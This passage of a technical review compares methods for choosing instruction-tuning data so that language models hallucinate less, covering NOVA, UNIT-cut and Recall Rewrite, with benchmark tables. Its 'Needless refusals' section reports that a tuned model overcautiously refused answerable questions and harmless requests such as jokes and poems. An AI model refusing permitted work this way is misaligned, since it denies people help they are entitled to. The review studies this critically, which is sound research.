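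SEI should therefore favour short targets whatever the model knows. The highest-ranked example has a one-word target and the lowest-ranked has a list of five songs, which fits, but two examples are weak evidence. After training on NOVA's 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, the model made 33.8 claims per biography, slightly more than the 32.0 after training on the whole dataset. This is some evidence against a strong bias in the final selection, because training on mostly very short targets would probably have made the biographies shorter. However, the quality score may have brought longer targets back in, and Si and colleagues don't report the length of the targets that each part of NOVA prefers.

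DeBERTa-large-mnli was trained on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs, and it labels 91.5% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. The accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues measured comes from question-answering data. Neither figure shows how well an NLI model compares two 300-word explanations. It might apply entailment so strictly that it matches almost none of them, or it might match two explanations because they share a topic, even if one gives a wrong date. Adding SEI raised the FActScore by 2.2 points, so its judgements must carry some useful information, but Si and colleagues did not check them by hand on Alpaca's answers.

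If SEI were loosened to accept any two texts that don't contradict each other, two biographies with no facts in common could match. A one-way test that checks only whether a sampled answer entails the target would be better, since extra facts in the sampled answer don't make the target less familiar. But it would still require a single answer to contain everything in the target, so a model that gave Hollenbeck's birthplace in one answer and her apprenticeship in another would fail.

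Every version of the test compares whole responses and returns one number, so none can identify which part of a target is unfamiliar. SEI could give a score of 0 both to a target with nine known facts and one unknown fact and to an entirely unfamiliar biography. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking each claim in the target separately.

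## Balancing familiarity against instruction-following quality

NOVA ranks examples by both familiarity and quality. Si and colleagues first tried familiarity alone and found that the tuned model hallucinated much less but also followed instructions much worse, so they added a quality score. They tested each part of the method by tuning LLaMA-3-8B on different selections from Alpaca-GPT4. MT-Bench grades here are on a 100-point scale.

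| Selection | Share of data | FActScore on BioGEN | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Familiarity alone | 5% | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Quality alone | 5% | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity and quality | 5% | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Compared with training on all the data, selecting by familiarity alone raised the FActScore by 13.7 points and lowered the MT-Bench score by 15.7. Selecting for quality as well restored the MT-Bench score but lowered the FActScore by 5.1 points.

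A model can raise its FActScore by making fewer claims, so the score of 55.6 may overstate how factual the familiarity-only model is. Si and colleagues don't report how many claims this model made per biography, although they do for the models in their main comparison. If it had learned to answer in a few words, GPT-4 would probably also give its answers low grades on MT-Bench.

### Why familiar examples can teach instruction-following badly

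Training on an example with a top familiarity score changes the model little, because the base model can already produce the answer. If the model gives the target "Doubtful" a probability of 80%, the loss is only 0.22, and a one-word answer contains nothing else to imitate. MT-Bench tests essays, role-play, code and worked reasoning, which require long, organised responses.

Familiarity also doesn't measure how well the target response is written. The entailment test compares meanings, so a clumsy explanation of why leaves turn yellow can score as high as a clear one, and a model trained on the clumsy explanation learns to write like it.

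The selection may also lack variety if it is mostly short questions with one right answer, and NOVA has no step that preserves variety. In *Clustering and Ranking*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the value of variety by dividing Alpaca into clusters of similar requests. They trained three models on 160 examples each, taking the four best examples from each of 40 clusters, the two best from each of 80, or the single best from each of 160. A judge model then compared the answers with reference answers, where a score of 1 means equal wins and losses. On one test set, the score rose from 1.23 to 1.29 to 1.37 as the number of clusters grew. On another, the 160-cluster model also did best, but the 80-cluster model did slightly worse than the 40-cluster one.

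Si and colleagues print only four examples from their two rankings of Alpaca, the first and last from each. When they rank by familiarity alone, the first example is a request for the opposite of "assured". When they add quality, it is a request to convert a three-entry dictionary to JSON. The model has to know JSON's syntax, but every fact it needs is in the prompt. Si and colleagues present this as a gain in complexity, but the gain is small. They don't report the lengths or types of the examples they kept, so it is unclear whether simplicity, poor wording or lack of variety caused most of the drop on MT-Bench.

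### Learning quality from experts' edits

NOVA's quality scores come from work in *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to train a model to revise instruction data automatically. Seventeen language experts checked 6,000 of Alpaca's examples against nine criteria, including safety, correctness, richness and tone. They set aside 1,088 as unsuitable and rewrote 2,301 of the others, and the whole effort took 129 person-days.

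Si and colleagues used the revisions to train a scoring model instead. They trained DeBERTa-large to read an instruction with its response and output one number. Their training data had 3,751 expert-revised pairs, more than Liu and colleagues report, and they don't explain the difference. For each pair, the number to predict was the edit distance $d_i$ between the original and the revised version. Training minimised the squared error

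$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g(q_i, r_i) - d_i\right)^2$$

where $g$ is the scoring model, $q_i$ an instruction and $r_i$ a response.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It measures how much the experts changed, and a badly flawed example probably needed more changes than a good one. However, it doesn't measure how much each change matters. Correcting a birth year from 1850 to 1841 takes two edits, while adding a friendly 60-character closing sentence takes 60.

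Liu and colleagues found that only 6.7% of the revised responses mainly corrected factual mistakes, miscalculations or violations of common sense, while 43.7% mainly gained detail, explanation or reasoning and 23.3% mainly changed in layout or tone. When they trained a model on these revisions and applied it to Alpaca, the average response grew from 43.9 to 143.1 words. A score learned from the same edits may therefore reward length. Longer answers usually contain more facts, so selecting data by such a score would conflict directly with selecting for familiarity.

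Si and colleagues also don't explain how their model learns which version is better. The edit distance between the original and the revision is the same in both directions, so it can't show which is better. If both versions were given the same number, the model would learn to score a poor answer and its corrected version alike. Si and colleagues may have used only the revisions, or reversed the sign for the originals. Liu and colleagues instead used edit distance to select the revisions their model could learn most from. Ge and colleagues used it to keep only pairs whose two versions clearly differed, then trained a model to tell the experts' version from the original. Their use is easier to justify because the label comes from the experts' preference rather than the edit distance.

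Si and colleagues tested their scoring model on 100 instructions from another dataset, each with two responses, one rated higher than the other for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The model picked the better response 92 times, GPT-4o 90 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo 85 times. So it learned to tell better responses from worse ones, at least for these pairs. But a gap of two in 100 is too small to show that it judges better than GPT-4o, and pairs in which one response is better on all four criteria are easy to judge. The test also compares two answers to the same instruction, whereas NOVA must compare answers to different instructions, such as a haiku and a reply to a tax question.

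### How averaging the ranks changes the selection

NOVA ranks the dataset once by familiarity and once by quality, with 1 as the best rank, and averages the two:

$$R_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{familiarity}} + R_{\text{quality}}\right)$$

The following ranks are invented, for three examples in a dataset the size of Alpaca (52,002 examples).

| Example | Familiarity rank | Quality rank | Average |
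|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, answered in one word | 100 | 30,000 | 15,050 |
| Why leaves turn yellow, clearly explained | 6,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Biography of Marta Hollenbeck | 45,000 | 500 | 22,750 |

The question about France ranks first on familiarity, and the biography ranks first on quality. Averaging the two measures puts the explanation of yellow leaves first, because it does fairly well on both.

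Whether an example makes the top 5% depends on how the two rankings are related. If they are unrelated, the cut-off falls at an average rank of about 8,200, so only the explanation gets in out of these three. An example with the best quality score could get in with a familiarity rank as low as about 16,400, nearly a third of the way down. The selected examples would also be less familiar on average, with a mean familiarity rank of about 5,500, compared with 1,300 when selecting by familiarity alone. If the best-written answers tend to be the least familiar, the filter has to go even further down the rankings. The lower familiarity probably accounts for much of the 5.1 points of FActScore that NOVA loses.

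A minimum standard for quality would avoid trading one score against the other. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) describes such a method for medical instruction data. It uses several sampled answers to score how well each example fits the base model's knowledge, then goes through the examples from best fit to worst. It keeps an example only if its quality score reaches a threshold and it adds variety to those already chosen, and it stops when the selection is full. With a minimum quality rank of 26,000, this procedure would reject the question about France and accept the explanation of yellow leaves. It would fill its quota long before it reached Hollenbeck's biography, because the unfamiliar facts would rank it low however good it is.

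Another way to preserve variety is to keep all the instructions and select among responses. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) starts with several candidate responses to each instruction and trains on the one with the highest probability under the base model. It compares this with training on a random candidate and on the least probable one, which can show whether the fit itself matters. But a high probability can reflect a familiar style as well as familiar facts, and the method needs more than one response per instruction.

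### Results with 5%, 10% and 15% of the data

Si and colleagues' main comparison adds two benchmarks to BioGEN and MT-Bench. LongFact has 120 prompts for long descriptions of concepts and 120 for objects, and they score the responses the same way as the biographies. FollowRAG prompts contain retrieved documents and format requirements. GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a full point, half a point or nothing. The table gives NOVA's results with LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over the parts of each benchmark.

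| Dataset | Share kept | BioGEN | LongFact | FollowRAG faithfulness | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 100% | 42.4 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 51.9 |
| Alpaca | 5% | 50.3 | 87.6 | 44.8 | 60.5 |
| Alpaca | 10% | 46.8 | 85.4 | 47.0 | 56.6 |
| Alpaca | 15% | 45.9 | 85.1 | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 100% | 41.9 | 82.6 | 38.1 | 64.3 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 5% | 50.5 | 87.7 | 45.3 | 64.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 10% | 48.1 | 86.2 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
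| Alpaca-GPT4 | 15% | 46.9 | 85.3 | 44.9 | 64.5 |

Every selected subset beat the full dataset on all three hallucination benchmarks. As NOVA kept more data, the gain shrank on BioGEN and LongFact but grew on FollowRAG with Alpaca. FollowRAG supplies the relevant documents and mainly tests whether a model can use them, so avoiding unfamiliar facts in training may matter less there.

Other base models also improved on BioGEN. With LLaMA-3-70B tuned on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, the FActScore rose from 53.7 to 60.9 and the MT-Bench score from 73.2 to 74.3. Qwen-2 7B, tuned on 5% of Alpaca, went from 40.3 to 49.1 on BioGEN. The original LLaMA 7B improved from 38.6 to 43.6, but it reached 44.1 with 15% of the data, so the strictest selection isn't always best.

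The MT-Bench scores are much less precise than their decimal places imply. If GPT-4's grades vary from question to question by about 2.5 points out of ten, an average over the benchmark's 80 first turns has a standard error of about 2.8 on a 100-point scale. The difference between 64.3 and 64.6 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and NOVA neither helped nor clearly hurt instruction-following on Alpaca-GPT4. The 8.6-point gain on Alpaca and the 15.7-point loss from familiarity alone are too large to dismiss as noise.

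### Selectors that ignore familiarity

Si and colleagues also compared NOVA with three methods that look only for good training examples. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), from *From Quantity to Quality* (2023), compares how hard the target is to predict with and without the instruction:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the target, given the instruction}}{\text{loss on the target alone}}$$

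A low ratio means that the instruction makes the answer easy. One example asks which emotion the tweet "I'm so frustrated right now!!" expresses, and its target is "Frustration". The instruction lowers the loss from 6.593 to 0.601, a ratio of 0.091, so IFD ranks the example low. NOVA would probably rank it near the top for familiarity, so the two aims can produce very different rankings. However, in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) measured how much each example helped a model with related requests when placed in the prompt, and found that harder examples tended to help less.

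CaR, from Ge and colleagues, takes the examples with the highest quality scores and adds the best one from each cluster. Nuggets selects examples that improve a model's performance on a range of tasks when the prompt contains them as a demonstration.

The comparison also includes FLAME-DPO and SELF-EVAL, which tune the model on the full, unmodified dataset and then train it further with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, here chosen for factuality. All the results are for LLaMA-3-8B and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset.

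| Method | BioGEN | Claims per biography | LongFact | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 41.9 | 32.0 | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| IFD, 5% | 46.7 | 39.2 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| CaR, 5% | 46.9 | 41.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 47.2 | 42.3 | 84.7 | 66.2 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.5 | 33.8 | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| FLAME-DPO | 46.3 | 27.6 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| SELF-EVAL | 47.2 | 31.6 | 85.2 | 53.1 |

The two preference-trained models hallucinated less than the model tuned on all the data, but scored 8 and 11 points lower on MT-Bench and about 5 and 4 points lower on Alpaca. NOVA did better on both hallucination and instruction-following, although Si and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves.

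NOVA's lead over the other selectors is smaller. It scored 3.3 FActScore points higher than Nuggets, but the Nuggets model wrote longer biographies. The average claim counts and scores imply that NOVA's biographies had fewer unsupported claims than Nuggets' (roughly 17 against 22) but also fewer supported ones (roughly 17 against 20). Length doesn't explain the whole lead, because on Alpaca the CaR model made fewer claims than NOVA's (16.2 against 17.9) and still scored 2.4 points lower.

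### The effect of training less

All the 5% selections have the advantage of a shorter training run, whichever examples they contain. Si and colleagues trained every model for three epochs with 16 examples per update, so the full dataset gave about 9,750 updates and a 5% selection gave about 490. Since the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments came mostly late in training, a short run on any 5% might avoid some of it, much as early stopping did.

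The other selectors' results fit this explanation. None of them measures familiarity, yet they gained 4.8 to 5.3 points on BioGEN, more than half of NOVA's 8.6. Their scores also fell as they kept more data, from 47.2 with 5% to 44.8 with 15% for Nuggets, and from 46.7 to 42.9 for IFD.

But shorter training can't explain all of the results. NOVA's ablation compares selections of the same size, so the models had the same number of updates. Selecting for quality alone scored 43.7, for quality and familiarity together 50.5, and for familiarity alone 55.6. On LongFact, too, IFD did slightly worse than training on all the data, while NOVA gained 5.1 points. Familiarity therefore seems to have its own effect, although equal numbers of examples can contain very different amounts of text.

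The size of that contribution depends on what a model trained on a random 5% of the data would have scored, and Si and colleagues don't report one. NOVA's advantage would be about 3.5 points if that model had scored 47, like the other selectors, and nearly 7 if it had scored only 43.7, like the quality score alone. Stopping the full-data run after 490 updates and training on NOVA's selection for 60 epochs (9,750 updates) would also help separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the choice of data. Without repeated runs, the normal variation between training runs is also unknown.

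Replacing the quality ranks with random ones would also test whether the quality score helps by identifying better answers. Ge and colleagues found that their scorer, trained on the same kind of expert revisions, could not distinguish well among Alpaca-GPT4's answers, which were nearly all good. Models trained on its selection did worse than models trained on the full dataset. If NOVA's scorer has the same weakness, averaging in its ranks would partly amount to mixing random numbers into the familiarity ranking. That would also bring back longer and more varied examples, so MT-Bench scores might recover even if the quality scores did not reflect quality.

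### Random selection and an outside test

Many methods for choosing instruction data do little or no better than random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used several of them to pick 10,000 examples from large datasets and tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection. No method consistently beat five random selections by more than 1%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many methods did worse than random selection when picking large sets from large pools. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that choosing the data often takes more resources than training on all of it.

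A selector can also look effective until someone compares it with a random sample of the same size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training on 15,607 reasoning examples selected for their structure scored 69.5, the same as training on all 62,562. A random set of 15,607 scored 69.0, so the selector's advantage was half a point, while the expected advantage was more than two.

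These studies measured general ability, not hallucination, and none of them tested a familiarity filter. Their results also vary. When Ge and colleagues trained a model on 1,017 random examples from Alpaca, it did worse than one trained on the whole dataset, while a model trained on CaR's selection of similar size did much better. Random selection may be harder to beat when the pool is large and its examples are already good.

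*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) tests NOVA as a baseline for its own method, using chat data with responses from DeepSeek-V3. It replaces NOVA's quality model with a much larger existing one. The factual score averages three benchmarks.

| Base model | Factual score, all data | Factual score, NOVA | IFEval, all data | IFEval, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
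| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 74.9 | 45.7 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 67.2 | 45.8 | 36.6 |

NOVA helped slightly on one model, helped somewhat more on another, and clearly hurt the third, which is the most similar to the LLaMA-3-8B used in the original experiments. Its score on IFEval's checkable instructions fell on two of the three models. The large rise on Qwen3-8B may be due more to a poor baseline than to NOVA, since the 8-billion-parameter model tuned on all the data scored 15 points below the 4-billion-parameter one.

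This evidence is weaker than a direct replication. Xu and colleagues had an interest in a competing method, and they don't report what share of the data they kept. All three factual benchmarks also put documents in the prompt, so they measure little of what a model recalls from its weights. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that NOVA works on any model and dataset.

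## Judging familiarity claim by claim, and what strict filtering costs

One score per response can't show which claims in it are unfamiliar, and responses that mix known and unknown claims are common. Becker and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B on crowd-written answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations. They split 3,467 English responses into 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 required knowledge. The model did not consistently recall a fifth of these, and those claims were spread over two-thirds of the responses. Discarding every response with an unknown claim would therefore remove two-thirds of the dataset, even though only a fifth of the claims that required knowledge were unknown.

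A developer can instead edit each response, deleting only the claims the model doesn't know and keeping the structure and tone it is supposed to learn. Two methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they decide which claims the model doesn't know.

### Removing claims the model finds improbable

The cheaper method uses the probabilities that the base model assigns to the words of a claim. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, built a filter that Becker and colleagues call UNIT-cut. It works like this:

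1. Split the target response into atomic claims.
2. At each token of a claim, list the tokens that the base model considers most probable, given the text before it.
3. Use an NLI model to label each alternative as entailing the original wording, contradicting it or neutral.
4. Calculate an uncertainty score for the claim from the probabilities of the entailing and contradicting alternatives.
5. Remove the quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty in the whole dataset, and have GPT-4o write up the rest as a new response.

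If $E_x$ is the set of alternatives to token $x$ that entail the original wording and $C_x$ the set that contradict it, the uncertainty of a claim $c$ is

$$U(c) = 1 - \prod_{x \in c} \frac{\sum_{t \in E_x} P(t)}{\sum_{t \in E_x \cup C_x} P(t)}$$

Suppose a target says that Marta Hollenbeck was born in Linz. After "was born in", the base model gives "Linz" a probability of 0.10, "Vienna" 0.30, "Graz" 0.10 and "the" 0.20. The NLI model labels "the" as neutral, so it is excluded. The other three probabilities add up to 0.50, and the ratio for "Linz" is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. If no other token has a plausible contradicting alternative, the claim's uncertainty is 0.8. Excluding neutral alternatives keeps doubt about phrasing from counting as doubt about the fact.

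The score has some weaknesses. Because it multiplies one ratio for each token, a claim with more informative words tends to look more uncertain. The text before a claim can also reveal the answer, since a model can easily produce "Austria" after "Linz". And the cut-off is relative, so the filter removes a quarter of the claims whether nearly all of them are familiar to the model or almost none are.

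Wu and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B with LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers full of niche facts. When they trained on the unfiltered answers, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% with a tenth of the data to 50.2% with all of it. When they removed the uncertain claims first, truthfulness improved as they added data, so more training can't explain the decline. But helpfulness fell. GPT-4o judged it by comparing two answers, under instructions to consider depth and detail and ignore correctness, so a filter that deletes details was unlikely to score well.

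They also looked for the threshold that best separated true from false claims in the tuned models' own answers. Its balanced accuracy was only about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter needs to detect unfamiliar claims rather than false ones, but such a weak link to truth is still a reason for caution.

### Asking the model about each claim

Becker and colleagues' own method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the base model can answer questions about a claim:

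1. Split the target response into claims, including knowledge that it uses without stating, and set aside the claims that need no stored knowledge.
2. Write five questions about each remaining claim that don't give the answer away.
3. Sample two answers to each question from the base model.
4. Label each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. Keep the claim if at least two questions have an entailing answer and at most two have a contradicting one.
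6. Delete the other claims with the smallest possible edits. If too little remains to answer the instruction, replace the whole response with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, does everything except the third step. If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of answers to question $j$ that entail and contradict the claim, the rule in step 5 is

$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2$$

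One target response stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten answers entailed the claim, and the other three, each to a different question, named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. Every question had at least one entailing answer, so the claim easily met the first condition. But three questions had a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so GPT-5 mini deleted the claim.

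That was probably a mistake, because nine of the ten answers gave the right year and a separate claim in the same response covered the city. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four answers that entailed it and six that were unrelated. Its questions named Kraków as the old capital, so there were fewer ways to answer wrongly.

The rule is stricter for some kinds of mistake than for others. The table shows how often the rule would keep a claim if the ten answers were independent.

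| Chance that an answer entails the claim | Claim kept if all other answers contradict it | Claim kept if all other answers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 82% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 70% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 95% | nearly 100% |

A fact that the model gets right half the time would usually fail if the model's wrong answers contradict the claim. Such facts resemble the MaybeKnown category, which worked best as training data in Gekhman and colleagues' quiz experiments, so the rule may remove some of the most useful data. In practice, 62.5% of the answers entailed the claim, 25.1% were unrelated and 12.4% contradicted it.

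The rule can remove true claims. One target contained the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten sampled answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the rule removed the claim, as intended.

Other deletions had less to do with the model's knowledge. Of the 8,199 removed claims, 1,575 had no contradicting answer and failed only because too few answers entailed them. For example, GPT-5 mini deleted a general statement about large language models because most sampled answers used "language model" without "large". Another 392 claims failed even though at least six of their ten answers entailed them, as in the Warsaw case.

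### The comparison on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several versions of the Open Assistant data with the same settings. One version came from FLAME, which uses the base model's own answers as targets. Another came from Evidence Rewrite, which also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the results on Biography, a set of 500 requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The score on answered prompts and the number of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

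| Training data | Refusals | FActScore | FActScore on answered prompts | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 33.4 | 32.6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4 | 52.4 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

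Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 depends heavily on refusals, each of which counts as fully supported. Without them, the average over the biographies that the model did write is

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{500 - 252} = \frac{13{,}000}{248} \approx 52.4$$

The same calculation gives 33.6 for standard tuning, so the gain shrinks from 42 points to 19. Even 19 points overstates the gain, because the model refused the hardest prompts and the two averages cover different people. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models on the 248 people for whom both wrote a biography. The standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%, a gain of about 8 points.

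The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. About 1,400 of the lost claims were in biographies that the new model refused to write, and about 1,100 were lost because it wrote shorter biographies. False claims fell by much more, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Someone who can't check the statements may prefer a refusal, but someone who checks every one may prefer more material.

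UNIT-cut removed fewer errors, cutting unsupported claims by about a third, but it kept the number of supported claims within 20 of standard tuning. The pattern was similar on WildHalu, a set of 500 real entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. There, UNIT-cut raised the FActScore from 74.4 to 79.4 and slightly increased the number of supported claims, from 8,059 to 8,111. Recall Rewrite reached 84.1, but with 55 refusals and only 6,157 supported claims.

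FLAME did not improve on standard tuning, which suggests that a base model's own answers are a poor guide to what it knows. Evidence Rewrite gained several points on both tests by checking those answers. Because the check deletes claims, the method first has the base model expand its initial answer to twice the length. Without this expansion, Evidence Rewrite's Biography score fell from 39.9 to 36.7, and its number of supported claims fell from 3,663 to 2,453.

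The loss of coverage may be avoidable. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest. This is not a controlled comparison, because Alibaba's version had far more training data and additional training stages. More data alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since a model given ordinary tuning on Tülu 3, a much larger public dataset, scored only 33.3.

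Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised its Biography score from 35.2 to 56.6, but the model refused 120 times and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Excluding refusals, the score rose from about 35 to about 43, a smaller gain than on Qwen.

### How much the refusal examples contribute

Recall Rewrite deletes claims from the training data and turns 302 of the 3,467 target responses into refusals. In a further set of runs, Becker and colleagues limited the refusals to 100 in every run while varying the rule for keeping claims, which helps separate the effects of the two changes.

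| Questions with an entailing answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Knowledge claims kept | Refusals on Biography | Supported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | At most 2 (default) | 79.4% | 66 | 2,989 | 49.7 |
| At least 2 | Any number | 84.7% | 38 | 3,870 | 42.9 |
| At least 1 | At most 2 | 83.2% | 34 | 3,854 | 45.3 |
| At least 2 | None | 62.3% | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3 |
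| At least 3, with both answers entailing | At most 2 | 53.6% | 65 | 3,198 | 53.2 |

The first row uses the same rule and 3,165 edited answers as the main experiment, and only the number of refusal examples differs. With 302 refusal examples, the model refused to write 252 biographies and scored 76.4. With 100, it refused 66 and scored 49.7, and its average on the biographies it wrote was about 42, no better than UNIT-cut's. So most of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut on Biography came from about 200 extra refusal examples, and the better test of familiarity contributed little that this benchmark can detect. A fair comparison would add the same refusals to the UNIT-cut data, which Becker and colleagues did not do.

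Stricter rules generally gave higher scores and fewer supported claims. The strictest rule was an exception: it deleted almost half of the knowledge claims but still produced more supported claims on Biography than the default. The two most lenient rules did no better than UNIT-cut on WildHalu and covered less. These are single training runs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

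### Varying only the share of known claims

To test whether unknown claims cause the hallucinations, Becker and colleagues built three datasets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 ordinary responses and the same 302 refusals. They chose which knowledge claims to keep in each response so that all, half or none of them were known to Qwen3-4B.

| Known share | Claims per training response | Refusals on Biography | Biography FActScore | Supported share in written biographies | WildHalu FActScore |
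|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 69.9 | 51.8% | 86.1 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 38.7 | 39.5% | 80.4 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 38.4 | 39.1% | 79.5 |

Raising the share of known claims from 0% to 50% made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gain appeared at 100%. In Gekhman and colleagues' quiz data, the decline was instead linear. Three data points are too few to show where between 50% and 100% the improvement begins.

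All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. We would expect this from Kang and colleagues' experiments, in which a model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions only when the responses to unfamiliar material in its training data were consistently refusals. When half the claims in the other answers are also unfamiliar, the model learns both to refuse and to guess. If this explanation is right, a developer who adds refusals but removes only some of the unknown claims may gain little.

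Becker and colleagues did not hold the number of claims per response fixed, so the datasets differed in more than their share of known claims. The fully known dataset had the longest responses, with 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in the fully unknown one. This probably doesn't account for the result, because the model trained on the longest responses wrote slightly shorter biographies than the other two, with about 18 claims each compared with 22 and 19.

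The share of known claims also can't be the only factor. About 79% of the knowledge claims in the original responses were known, yet the standard model scored 34.1, lower than the model trained on no known claims. The three special datasets were smaller, included refusals and had been edited by GPT-5 mini, and any of these differences could have added a few points.

### Needless refusals

On Biography, the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were mostly appropriate. For 224 of the 252 people it refused to describe, less than 40% of what the standard model wrote was true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer. The standard model described only one of the 252 people mostly correctly. On WildHalu, it was mostly correct on 8 of the 55 topics that the Recall Rewrite model refused, including the drug Lovenox, where all 21 of its claims were correct.

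UnknownBench tests refusals with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones either rest on false premises (FalseQA) or mention things that don't exist (NEC and RefuNQ). Becker and colleagues report precision, the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. Because the two groups are the same size, the share of answerable questions the model refused can be calculated from precision and recall.

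| Test | Training data | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Original responses | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC | Original responses | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Original responses | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

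Recall Rewrite caught more unanswerable questions on all three tests, but it roughly doubled the refusals of answerable ones. On RefuNQ, the model refused almost half of the answerable questions. Some of these refusals may be right for a model of this size, because it may not know the answer even when one exists. Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 on every test. Its accuracy rose on NEC and RefuNQ but fell slightly on FalseQA.

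The clearest loss was on IFEval, where accuracy fell from 57.5% with the standard model to 54.3% with the Recall Rewrite model. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of which asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. It got 4 of those 30 right, while the standard model got 20, which accounts for 3.0 of the 3.2 points lost. On the prompts it did not refuse, the two models scored almost the same, at 56.5% and 56.3%.

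The model seems to have learned this behaviour from its training data. One of the 302 refusals was a reply to "Tell me a funny joke!", although a joke needs little factual recall. GPT-5 mini checks whether an edited response still answers the instruction, and it sometimes did this badly. In 7 cases it substituted a refusal although no claim had failed the test, and in 114 cases at most a quarter of the knowledge claims had failed. More than half of the 114 replaced answers contained code. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim has failed, but that would correct only the 7 clearest cases.

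Other abilities changed less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 2.3 points, but the model refused none of them and its errors looked like ordinary reasoning mistakes. The average over four general benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 68.9.

### Facts a model stores but can't recall

A model that fails every question about a fact may still have stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the text. For example, if the text said where the band Oasis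 played its first gig, a reversed question would name the club and ask for the band.

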